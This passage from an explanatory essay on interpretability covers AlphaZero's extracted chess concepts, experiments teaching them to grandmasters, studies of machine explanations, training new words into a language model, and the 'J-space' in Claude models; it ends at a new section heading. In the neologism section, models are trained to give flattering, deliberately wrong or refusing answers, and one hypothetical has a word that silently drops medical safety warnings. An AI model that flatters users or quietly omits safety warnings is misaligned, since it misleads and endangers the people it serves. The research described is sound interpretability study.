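The vector in the earlier example was (1, 0, 0). Suppose the first direction for AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The closest we can get to the vector is 0.6 times this direction, or (0.36, 0.48, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8. If the first direction for human games is (0, 1, 0), it is perpendicular to the vector, so the error is 1. The novelty score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If we then add a second direction to each list, (0, 0, 1) for AlphaZero and (1, 0, 0) for the human games, AlphaZero's error stays at 0.8 while the human error falls to 0, and the score drops to 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

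Since the result can depend on how many directions are used, Schut and colleagues tried various numbers and accepted a concept only if its score was positive for all of them. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student test. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 24 would pass the student test, and 17 of those would also pass this one.

The score is biased towards AlphaZero, because both the vectors and the directions on one of the two lists come from AlphaZero's games. More than a quarter of the concepts failed anyway, so this bias doesn't guarantee a positive score. To estimate its size, one could extract a concept that people certainly have, such as control of space, from AlphaZero's games in the same way and score it.

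A more basic problem is that both lists describe activations inside AlphaZero. When a grandmaster's game goes through the network, the activations reflect what AlphaZero detects in the positions, which may be quite different from what the grandmaster saw. A player might reach a position that illustrates a deep idea without noticing the idea. AlphaZero would detect it, and the score would count it as present in human games even if no person had ever thought of it.

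The opposite mistake is also possible: a concept that people know but seldom find practical would rarely appear in their games, and could be mistaken for new. A grandmaster might understand the plan behind Qc1 but reject it as too risky with ten minutes left on the clock. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat opponents with limited strength, time and energy, whereas AlphaZero was trained to play optimally. The novelty score measures AlphaZero's internal response to human games. It can't establish that a concept belongs to M−H, the concepts that only the machine has, because H includes everything people know and not only what they play.

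The score also depends on how recent the human games are, since players adopt ideas from programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Shin and colleagues reported that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by departing from traditional strategies. In chess, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published a book about AlphaZero's strategies in 2019.

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score for novelty partly because judging novelty by descriptions is subjective. A concept may resemble a familiar idea, such as giving up a piece for long-term compensation, and still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. They add that any description will resemble existing concepts, because its words already stand for familiar ideas. This is a fair reason not to rely on descriptions, but it doesn't make the score a measure of human knowledge.

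### Links to familiar concepts

To get some idea of what the new concepts mean, Schut and colleagues built a graph that links them to labelled concepts from Stockfish and from a collection of positions that illustrate strategic themes. The weight of each link depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

They illustrate the graph with a different concept from the one behind Qc1. In one of its prototypes, White moves a bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached directly. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. In another prototype, a quiet queen move prepares a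 pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which gains space and opens the position.

In the graph, this concept has a positive link to White's space, which fits a plan that gains space. The link from space back to the concept is negative, which Schut and colleagues suggest is because space is easier to gain when White has little of it. The concept and recapturing have positive links in both directions, perhaps because White regains material later in the plan.

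These links give a rough location for the concept, but many different ideas involve both space and recapturing. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report 180,609 links out of a possible 625,681, or 29%, so a typical concept is linked to a large share of the others and someone has to decide which links to mention. The graph also describes a machine concept entirely through human ones, which works best for a concept that recombines known ideas. This one seems to do that, since Schut and colleagues say that its elements are known individually and that their combination is new. Even so, they admit that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what exactly the two prototypes have in common.

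The Lichess post offers a simpler explanation for moves like the detour to g5. Its author argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something further along. AlphaZero's advantage would then be in calculation rather than concepts. This is plausible for the bishop move, which depends on a capture four moves later. The student networks are some evidence against it as a general explanation. They learned from the prototypes to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions without any search, so their improvement didn't come from calculating further ahead. But a person may still need to calculate to find the same move.

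### Related work on Leela Chess Zero and Go

Schut and colleagues can't release AlphaZero's code or games, which belong to Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly. But outsiders can study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, kept the comparison between preferred and inferior lines but replaced the separate vector for each concept with a sparse autoencoder. Training divides the autoencoder's dictionary into features that a preferred and an inferior line from the same starting position share and features that distinguish them.

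If the second part captured what makes a line good in general, a probe that uses it should distinguish preferred lines from inferior ones in new positions. Poupart's probe scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and 0.58 when it used both parts of the dictionary. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. This suggests that separating good lines from bad ones across many positions is much harder than finding a vector that does so in one. It doesn't contradict the AlphaZero results, since a concept may matter in only a few positions and the dictionary may have been poor. Poupart found the dictionary hard to train, and some of its features worked almost like lookup tables for particular lines.

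The features Poupart presents are familiar. One seems to respond to the safety of pieces and another to threats by a rook. He picked these examples by hand and didn't test for novelty, so they provide little evidence about whether Leela also has concepts that people lack.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) describes an earlier project on Go that started from human vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues did when they probed AlphaZero. The researchers collected 10,000 games with written comments and used players' terms, such as "ladder" and "bad shape", to study what game-playing networks compute.

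## Teaching machine concepts to people as a test

An earlier version of AlphaZero learned the extracted chess concepts from examples, but it had the same design as its teacher, so we can't conclude that people could learn them. Teaching people would test this directly. In 1988, the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed a standard for such teaching. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes its three levels. Weak machine learning gets better at a task with more data. Strong machine learning also expresses what it learns in symbols people can read. Machine learning is ultra-strong only if people who study its explanations do better on new cases than people who learn by themselves.

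Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turn this criterion into a subtraction:

effect = accuracy with the machine's explanation − accuracy from the examples alone

Suppose people solve 50% of problems before any training, 65% after studying examples alone, and 70% after studying the examples with an explanation. The explanation accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gain, and the examples account for the other 15. If people score lower with the explanation than with the examples alone, the explanation did harm.

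Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues were the first to show, in 2018, that a machine could meet the criterion. They used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. For example, X is Y's grandparent if X is a parent of a parent of Y. People given the learned rules did better on new examples. Anyone who knows the word "parent" can follow the grandparent rule, but an AlphaZero concept is a list of thousands of weights with no words attached, so Schut and colleagues had to teach their concepts by example.

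### Four grandmasters

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues thank the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik co-wrote the earlier AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four already knew the program well. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all.

In the first phase, players chose moves in four positions for each concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in four new positions for each concept. Chess students often learn from themed puzzles this way, but here nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

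| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The published version gives the fourth player's second score as 7 out of 15, but the 6-point improvement printed next to it and the preprint's 44% both fit 7 out of 16. With that correction, the four players' combined correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 52 (46%).

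All four players improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If we treat every answer as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 3 to 39 percentage points. Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from the first player. Together, the other three went from 13 to 19 correct answers out of 40, which could well be chance.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Whole-number changes that fit these counts and add up to 11, the total implied by the average, have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain could still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32, but only if we treat the 13 concepts as independent, even though they came from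 just four players.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had none, so we can't do Michie's subtraction. Schut and colleagues concede that the second phase may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less of a problem with top players, who routinely look for such moves. But even a little priming could be enough to raise scores. Suppose a player hesitates between four moves in each position and picks one at random, scoring 25%. If the player notices that AlphaZero's answer is never one of the two most natural moves, the score rises to 50%, slightly more than the players achieved, even though the player hasn't learned any specific concept.

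The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. A different move that was just as good would have counted as wrong too.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

The preprint details one apparent success, involving the concept that links the bishop's detour to g5 with the quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice. The player who studied it missed AlphaZero's move in all four initial positions, then found it in two of the four new ones. In one of those two, White first moves a bishop, forcing a black rook to retreat and defend a pawn, and then starts to play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which improves Black's pieces and discourages White from advancing a pawn.

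Improving from zero out of four to two out of four is weak evidence that a player learned any single concept. A player who always had a 25% chance of finding AlphaZero's move would miss it in all of the first four positions and find it in at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. With 13 concepts, we would expect about one such result even if nobody had learned anything.

A different player seems to have missed a concept about valuing space above material. In a position from the first phase, White is a pawn down, and the player correctly advanced a pawn on the kingside. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the player explained the idea well, saying that Black had no active moves and White was in no hurry. In a position from the third phase, AlphaZero again advances a pawn instead of going after material, this time on the a-file. The player considered this move but rejected it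 because Black could keep the extra material by moving a rook to c5. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook is badly placed there, and White keeps advancing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples. But the player had chosen the right move once and could describe the plan. The player just did not weigh space against material the way AlphaZero does. We would expect this kind of failure with a recombined concept, where the person knows every component but keeps combining them in the usual way.

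### Explanations that made people worse

Experiments that included a group that studied alone provide better evidence about teaching, though they taught logical rules rather than concepts from a neural network. Ai and colleagues first used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with three groups of people and found no consistent effect. They attributed this partly to the adults' experience of the game, so they disguised it. In their Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories, three on each of three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond exactly to the nine squares of noughts and crosses.

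The program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two territories of a winning three with the third still free. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, in a position where the player's next move creates two pairs.

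The main comparison involved 58 people with middling initial scores. All of them practised on examples and learned which moves were right, and half also received explanations in words and pictures. The explanations helped with wins in two moves (p = 0.028), made no difference for wins in one move, and made people worse at wins in three moves (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern by a *cognitive window*, outside which an explanation doesn't help. One limit is the size of the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through the possible rules, whose number grows with each clause. In this experiment, their formula gives 32ⁿ possible rules for n clauses. That is 1,024 for two clauses, about a million for four, and about 34 billion for seven, the number in the rule for winning in three moves. From written answers, they estimate that participants recruited online could handle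 two clauses and a group of students could handle four.

The other limit is that an explanation helps only if applying the learned rule takes less effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. For wins in one move, the learned rule amounts to "make a move that wins", so it saves no effort.

The cognitive window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated its first limit from people in the same experiment, and there were only three kinds of question to explain. The comparison between groups is more useful here. People who studied only the examples did better at three-move wins than those who also received the explanation, so the explanation must have been at fault. Without the examples-only group, the experiment would have looked like evidence that people find three-move wins hard to learn.

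Some participants also described the strategy behind some of their moves. Of 86 descriptions of three-move wins, none met the researchers' standard for a high-quality answer, but 57% of the moves were right. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the researchers had asked about wrong and hesitant moves first, so the participants' overall accuracy was probably higher. A test that requires people to state a concept would therefore miss some of what they have learned. This fits Kuhn's view that people can learn a concept they can't translate.

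### Explanations written by language models

Ai and colleagues (2025) taught people a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults into two equal groups. If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits on average. The same strategy works for finding a blocked water pipe or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers also tested whether people could transfer it to those problems.

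Their system first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, which language models then turned into plain English. Three models, two of which had written explanations themselves, scored the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Experts then chose from the top quarter, and had to discard some high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations written by language models, and 42 received shorter ones written by experts.

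The planned analysis, which covered the whole sample, found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on the first question. Within this group, the expert explanations helped with circuits, while the language models' explanations were no better than no explanation. This is weak evidence for preferring the expert explanations, because the researchers ran this analysis after the planned one and divided people by their answer to a single question.

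DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations. Both are now well behind the strongest models, and newer models may write better explanations. The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of using language models to judge explanations. The judges rated the new explanations higher than the hand-written templates from earlier teaching studies, but the high scores didn't predict any benefit to people. Automated scores for feature labels have the same weakness, because they measure whether a language model can use a description, not whether a person can learn the concept from it.

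### Order and practice

The order of lessons can also affect how well people learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught merge sort to people with no programming background, using materials that showed fruit of different weights and a balance scale. Merge sort repeatedly merges short ordered lists into longer ones. People learned sorting better when they were taught merging first, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. A researcher who had tried only the other order might have underestimated what these people could learn. This risk is greater with a network's concepts, because nobody knows in advance which ones a learner needs first.

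Professional Go players have had far more practice with machine concepts than anyone in these experiments. Shin and colleagues reported that professionals' play has improved since AlphaGo. This is useful evidence because Go has a long written tradition, so researchers can check whether a way of playing is new. But Shin and colleagues didn't randomly assign players to study with programs, so other changes in how professionals train may explain part of the improvement. Their result also doesn't identify any concept that players learned. Some players may have come to understand the game in a new way, and others may have memorised sequences the programs often play.

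### What success shows

A well-designed experiment can show that people are able to learn a machine concept, but the concept may not be new to them. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the positions before any teaching, so they may have already known some of the concepts and only needed reminding that they applied. Their comments are more direct evidence of novelty. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", though a move can seem unnatural even to someone who knows the idea behind it.

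The learner's concept may also differ from the network's. The positions for one AlphaZero concept might all fit a simpler rule, such as "improve your worst piece before you attack". A player who had learned only this rule would also do well on the new positions, because the same vector selected those too. The test would not distinguish the two concepts, just as observing green emeralds does not distinguish "green" from "grue".

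Finally, the network may not use the concept that the researchers extracted. For known strategic themes, Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when they shifted its activations towards the vector for that theme. The effect was largest for the vectors that were most accurate on labelled positions. This suggests that their method can find directions that influence AlphaZero's moves. It doesn't show that the vectors they used to teach the grandmasters influence its moves, and a grandmaster's success can't show that either.

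### What failure shows

A failure is even harder to interpret. The concept may be unlearnable, which is the possibility that matters most here, but the failure could also have other causes. The explanation may be harmful, as in the Island Game, the lessons may come in a bad order, or four examples may be too few. The learner may lack some background, or may have learned the concept but not trusted it enough to play the move. The vector may also be noise that doesn't represent any concept.

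A concept that people can't learn fails every teaching test by definition, so researchers who keep only the concepts that pass will never report one. Suppose they extract 100 concepts from each of two networks and try to teach them all to people. The first network has 10 unlearnable concepts, and the researchers keep 80 of the other 90. The second has 60, and they keep 35 of the other 40. A reader who sees only the published concepts can't tell which network has more unlearnable ones.

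Schut and colleagues filtered their concepts with a student network, not with people, so the grandmasters could have been shown a concept that only a network can learn. The five concepts on which scores fell or stayed the same are possible examples, but with only four puzzles before and four after, chance could easily explain all five. An auditor would also want to examine the candidates that the filter removed, since some may have been hard to teach and could still affect what a network does.

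### A better test

A better experiment would separate what players learn about a concept from what they learn about AlphaZero's style. Half the players could study concept A and the other half concept B, before all of them solve puzzles for both. Suppose everyone starts at 25%, then scores 50% on the concept they studied and 40% on the other. The 15-point gain on the other concept would come from general practice and priming, and the additional 10 points on the studied concept from learning that concept. Easier puzzles for one concept are unlikely to explain the difference, because each concept serves as the comparison for the other.

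To detect a difference of 10 points reliably, the experiment would need about 384 answers on the concepts players studied and 384 on the concepts they didn't. That would take 32 players, each solving 12 puzzles of each kind, or more players if each player's answers tend to be right or wrong together. There are too few world champions for this, but strong amateurs would be good enough for testing whether people can learn a concept. The researchers could give the same puzzles to a few top players without any teaching, to see whether the concept is new to them.

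Some puzzles should have a natural move as the answer, so that players can't do well just by choosing strange ones. Others should be positions where the vector and the most obvious human description of the concept lead to different moves, so that players' choices show which of the two they learned. An independent chess program should rate each move, so that players get credit for strong alternatives to AlphaZero's choice.

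To learn more from failures, the researchers could teach a known human concept of similar difficulty by the same method. If players can't learn that one either, the method is at fault. They could also vary the number and order of examples and the type of explanation. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. The researchers should also include a random sample of the concepts that their filters rejected, and publish all the results.

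Suppose that after all this, no player has learned one of the concepts, however many examples they have seen, while a student network learns it quickly from the same positions. This would be fairly strong evidence that the concept is hard for people in particular. It would not prove that people can't learn it, because an untried method, such as giving the concept a name, might work.

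## Giving machine concepts new words

A name gives people a fixed way to refer to a concept while they are still learning what it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs many such names. They assume that people and machines form different concepts, and they expect differences even where both seem to share a concept, such as "high-quality code". On this view, understanding a network is a communication problem, and people often solve such problems by coining a new word, or *neologism*.

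### Why old words may not be enough

Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin" for ideas that would otherwise take a sentence or more to describe each time. Words also combine easily in ways that paragraph-long definitions can't, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A new word may also help researchers avoid reading their own expectations into a concept. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the neuron's concept its own name, because calling it "sentiment" can make researchers think they already know what it is. The labeller who wrote "cooking" for a feature that responds to irreversible steps would have had more reason to keep investigating it if she had used an invented word.

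Hewitt and colleagues think a good new word has a middle level of abstraction. Hardly anyone would use a word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vaguer, but people find both useful. For the same reason, the researchers consider a complete account of a network's circuits too detailed and tests of its inputs and outputs too coarse. Frequency of use is a questionable guide for an auditor, however, because the concept she most needs to discuss might affect only one conversation in a million.

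They also want the concept to be one that a learner could grasp with help. This limits the proposal to unnamed and recombined concepts, because a learner couldn't grasp an unlearnable one even with help.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that people can already describe anything new by combining old words. They write that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, although the description might be long and cumbersome. Their argument is therefore weaker than their title. It gives good reasons to think that discussing machine concepts in existing words would be slow and awkward, but not that it would be impossible. Even if every concept can be described, some may be unlearnable, because a complete description can still be too long for anyone to apply.

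### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model first converts each word or piece of a word (a *token*) in a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Neologism learning* adds one new token to the model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behaviour doesn't change when the new word is absent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To create a word for flattery, they had a stronger language model write three flattering answers to each of 700 questions. They added the request "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the blank. They then trained the word's embedding to make the flattering answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to Gemma's normal answers.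 The training data never defined the word.

They did this for seven simple concepts and tested each word on 100 new questions. For some concepts, they counted words or sentences. For others, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, rated the answers from 1 to 10. They then calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the new word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

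For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers averaged 90, a gap of 697. The new word closed 105% of that gap, so Gemma's answers fell to about 55 words, shorter than the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Best synonym | Long definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 24% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 58% | 110% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 86% | 98% |
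| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 24% | 127% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The method also worked for five more complex concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for methods of controlling language models. One concept involves islands, and an example answer used to train its word compares someone hoping for a promotion to a person surrounded by water. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the five words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 overall, close to Gemma's scores when the prompt described the concept in plain English.

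### Asking the model for a definition

The other two columns of the table come from asking Gemma what each new word means, which Hewitt and colleagues call *self-verbalization*. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply was that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", even though Gemma had seen only examples of them and no description. But a language model can produce a plausible definition that has nothing to do with how it uses the word.

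The *plug-in test* checks whether the definition of a new word causes the same behaviour as the word itself. Researchers replace the word in the prompt with its definition and measure how much of the word's effect the definition reproduces. If "Give me a ___ answer" produces short replies and the definition produces equally short ones, the definition passes. Automated feature labelling has no equivalent step, because its judge only predicts when a feature will fire.

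Single synonyms closed 39% of the gap on average, even when Hewitt and colleagues chose the best one for each concept. Long definitions closed 83%. To write each definition, they asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about the word, asked nearly the same questions without the word, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn both sets of answers into one instruction.

This procedure makes it harder to know what Gemma itself could describe. If the new word makes Gemma's questionnaire answers very short, Gemini can write "be brief" from their length alone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like", since Gemini may have noticed how often "like" appeared in the answers.

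### Machine-only synonyms

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word they had trained on single-sentence answers. Gemma's synonyms included "lack", which they took for a mistake. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. Its recipe for tiramisu included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, adds that explicitly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own label did.

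Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that people would see as unrelated to a concept but that have a similar effect on a model. One example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

Some of these synonyms may come from the words used to start training. Each new embedding began as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding. The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma's main synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its main synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both sets fit the starting words, and the second set had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like". The embedding for flattery also began as "single", which is fairly close in meaning to "unique" and "unrivaled". Researchers could test this explanation by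 training the same concept from several unrelated starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

This explanation doesn't obviously cover "lack". However, a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing and reply briefly, so showing that the synonym is machine-only would require a test with people. Even if it is, it stands for brevity, a concept people have. Machine-only synonyms are therefore evidence that models associate words with concepts differently than people do, but they are not examples of concepts without a human counterpart. The plug-in test is also limited, because "lack" passes it fairly well but would teach a person almost nothing about the new word.

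### Definitions that pass for the wrong reason

A definition can also pass the plug-in test while describing a different concept. The long definition for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself. It included instructions for Gemma to answer with a randomly selected word or "a random string of characters". Such an answer is wrong, so it scores well for wrongness. But someone who had read only this definition wouldn't expect other kinds of wrong answers, such as a confident claim that Paris is the capital of Italy.

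The test can catch only differences that the researchers measure. Suppose a word trained on short answers also makes a model leave out safety warnings when someone asks about medicines. The definition "answer briefly" could match the word on length, and the researchers would miss this effect unless they included medical questions and checked for warnings. Testing more kinds of prompts and more properties of the answers would reduce the risk, but researchers would still have to think of those properties.

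*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has established when self-verbalization works, and asks whether self-verbalization is less likely for concepts that depend less on particular words. The answer depends partly on which internal information a model can use in its descriptions.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify this information in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since superseded. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand passages:

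**v**(w) = average of [change in the score of token w / change in the activation]

Here **v**(w) is a direction with one weight for each number in the activation. Suppose raising the first number by one unit would raise the score of "spider" by 3 in one passage, raise it by 1 in another and lower it by 1 in a third. The first weight in the "spider" direction is the average of these changes, 1. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and keeps the general tendency to use the word.

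The *Jacobian lens* is a dictionary of directions, somewhat like a sparse autoencoder's, except that every direction already has a word attached. The *J-space* is the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

These directions affect what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" one, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 such questions.

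The J-space is nevertheless a small part of the model. It never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what an equally large set of random directions would. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, after they excluded sparse autoencoder features that mainly trigger the next token, at most about 15% of the remaining features aligned closely with the J-space in any layer.

Activation patterns for concepts with ordinary names also lie mostly outside the J-space, so the other 90% or so need not consist of concepts without human names. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations that prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" produce, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. Only 6–7% of the resulting pattern typically lay in the J-space, but this small part had the most influence on which concept the model reported. The researchers scaled the two parts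 to the same size and replaced each with the corresponding part for another concept. The new concept entered the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the J-space part, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

### What runs without words

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When they asked the model for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have used other information about the language to continue the text.

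Line length is an even clearer case. When the model continued a text with lines of a certain width, it started new lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines. The model therefore used the number of characters in a line, a concept anyone can name, to break lines without converting it into words, though it did convert it when a question required this.

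The autoencoder features that Gurnee and colleagues show from outside the J-space are also mundane. One responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to the variable in a loop that counts down. They describe these features as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. This is some evidence against the idea that the wordless part of a model is full of exotic concepts, although the features they could describe are also the least likely to be exotic.

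The researchers tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active word directions at each position over a range of layers. With the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but the detailed results are more mixed. Performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell well below that of a smaller Claude model.

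The lens can display only tokens that already exist, which limits its use for studying unnamed concepts. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by training other models to describe an activation in short phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, but this measure is rescaled and can't be compared with the 10%. At some positions, the lens shows words that make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or "genuine content we are failing to recognize". If Claude has a concept that people lack, it could appear at these positions.

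### Starting from the machine's side

Most of the new words in these experiments came from human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues first chose to create a word for flattery and then collected examples of it. The word's learned meaning might include something unexpected from the examples, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal a concept that nobody had thought of.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* already replies to this objection: researchers can train a word on pairs of behaviours whose difference they don't yet understand. In the paper's closest attempt at this, Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers used the best and worst as training pairs for a word meaning roughly "good by Gemma's standards". When asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive recipes, which it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked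 for a recipe that was "extremely *not* good", Gemma refused, and answers to such requests averaged 3.2. Gemma gives most answers a 4, so the 3.8 is little evidence that the word raised quality. The refusal is more informative, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings and the training prompts never included "not".

The later experiments on neologism learning included a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. No human category defines this group. Gemma produced such answers in 67% of cases with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. The word seems partly to convey brevity, since 63% of the answers were also short, but it conveys something else too. When Hewitt and colleagues used another new word to request answers with more numbers, 10% were more probable under Gemini and 5% were short. Adding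 the word for probable answers raised the share of more probable answers to 24%, while the share of short ones fell to 4%. A good definition of whatever caused this increase would be more useful than a definition of flattery, because nobody chose that property in advance.

The same method could start from an unlabelled direction, such as an autoencoder entry that nobody can describe. Researchers would amplify the direction while the model answers a set of questions, pair these answers with normal ones, and train a word on the difference. They would have no human concept to score, but they could run the plug-in test on the direction's reading. Suppose the reading averages 1 for normal answers and 5 for amplified ones. A definition that raises it to 3 closes half the gap, so the researchers would know that the definition is incomplete even if they couldn't say what it lacks.

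The model's definition of a concept without any human name might never get much further. The length of a line could enter the J-space on request because numbers could express it, but a concept that matches no existing word or phrase would have to appear as a mixture of nearby ones. The new word could still be useful, because people can combine it with ordinary language without knowing what it means. They could ask for answers that have the property, answers that lack it, and answers on the same subject that have slightly more of it. This would give learners as many contrasting examples as they needed, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only four positions for each.

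## Medical and biological networks that detect what specialists could not

Medical archives contain far more contrasting examples than the grandmasters had, and hospitals often record facts about the patient alongside each image. Researchers can therefore train a network to predict one of these facts from the image and check its answers against the record. If the network can predict the fact and specialists cannot, the image contains a usable pattern that the specialists have not noticed. The fact, such as "male", is an ordinary human concept, but people may lack a concept of the visual pattern behind the prediction.

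### Described afterwards: sex differences in the retina

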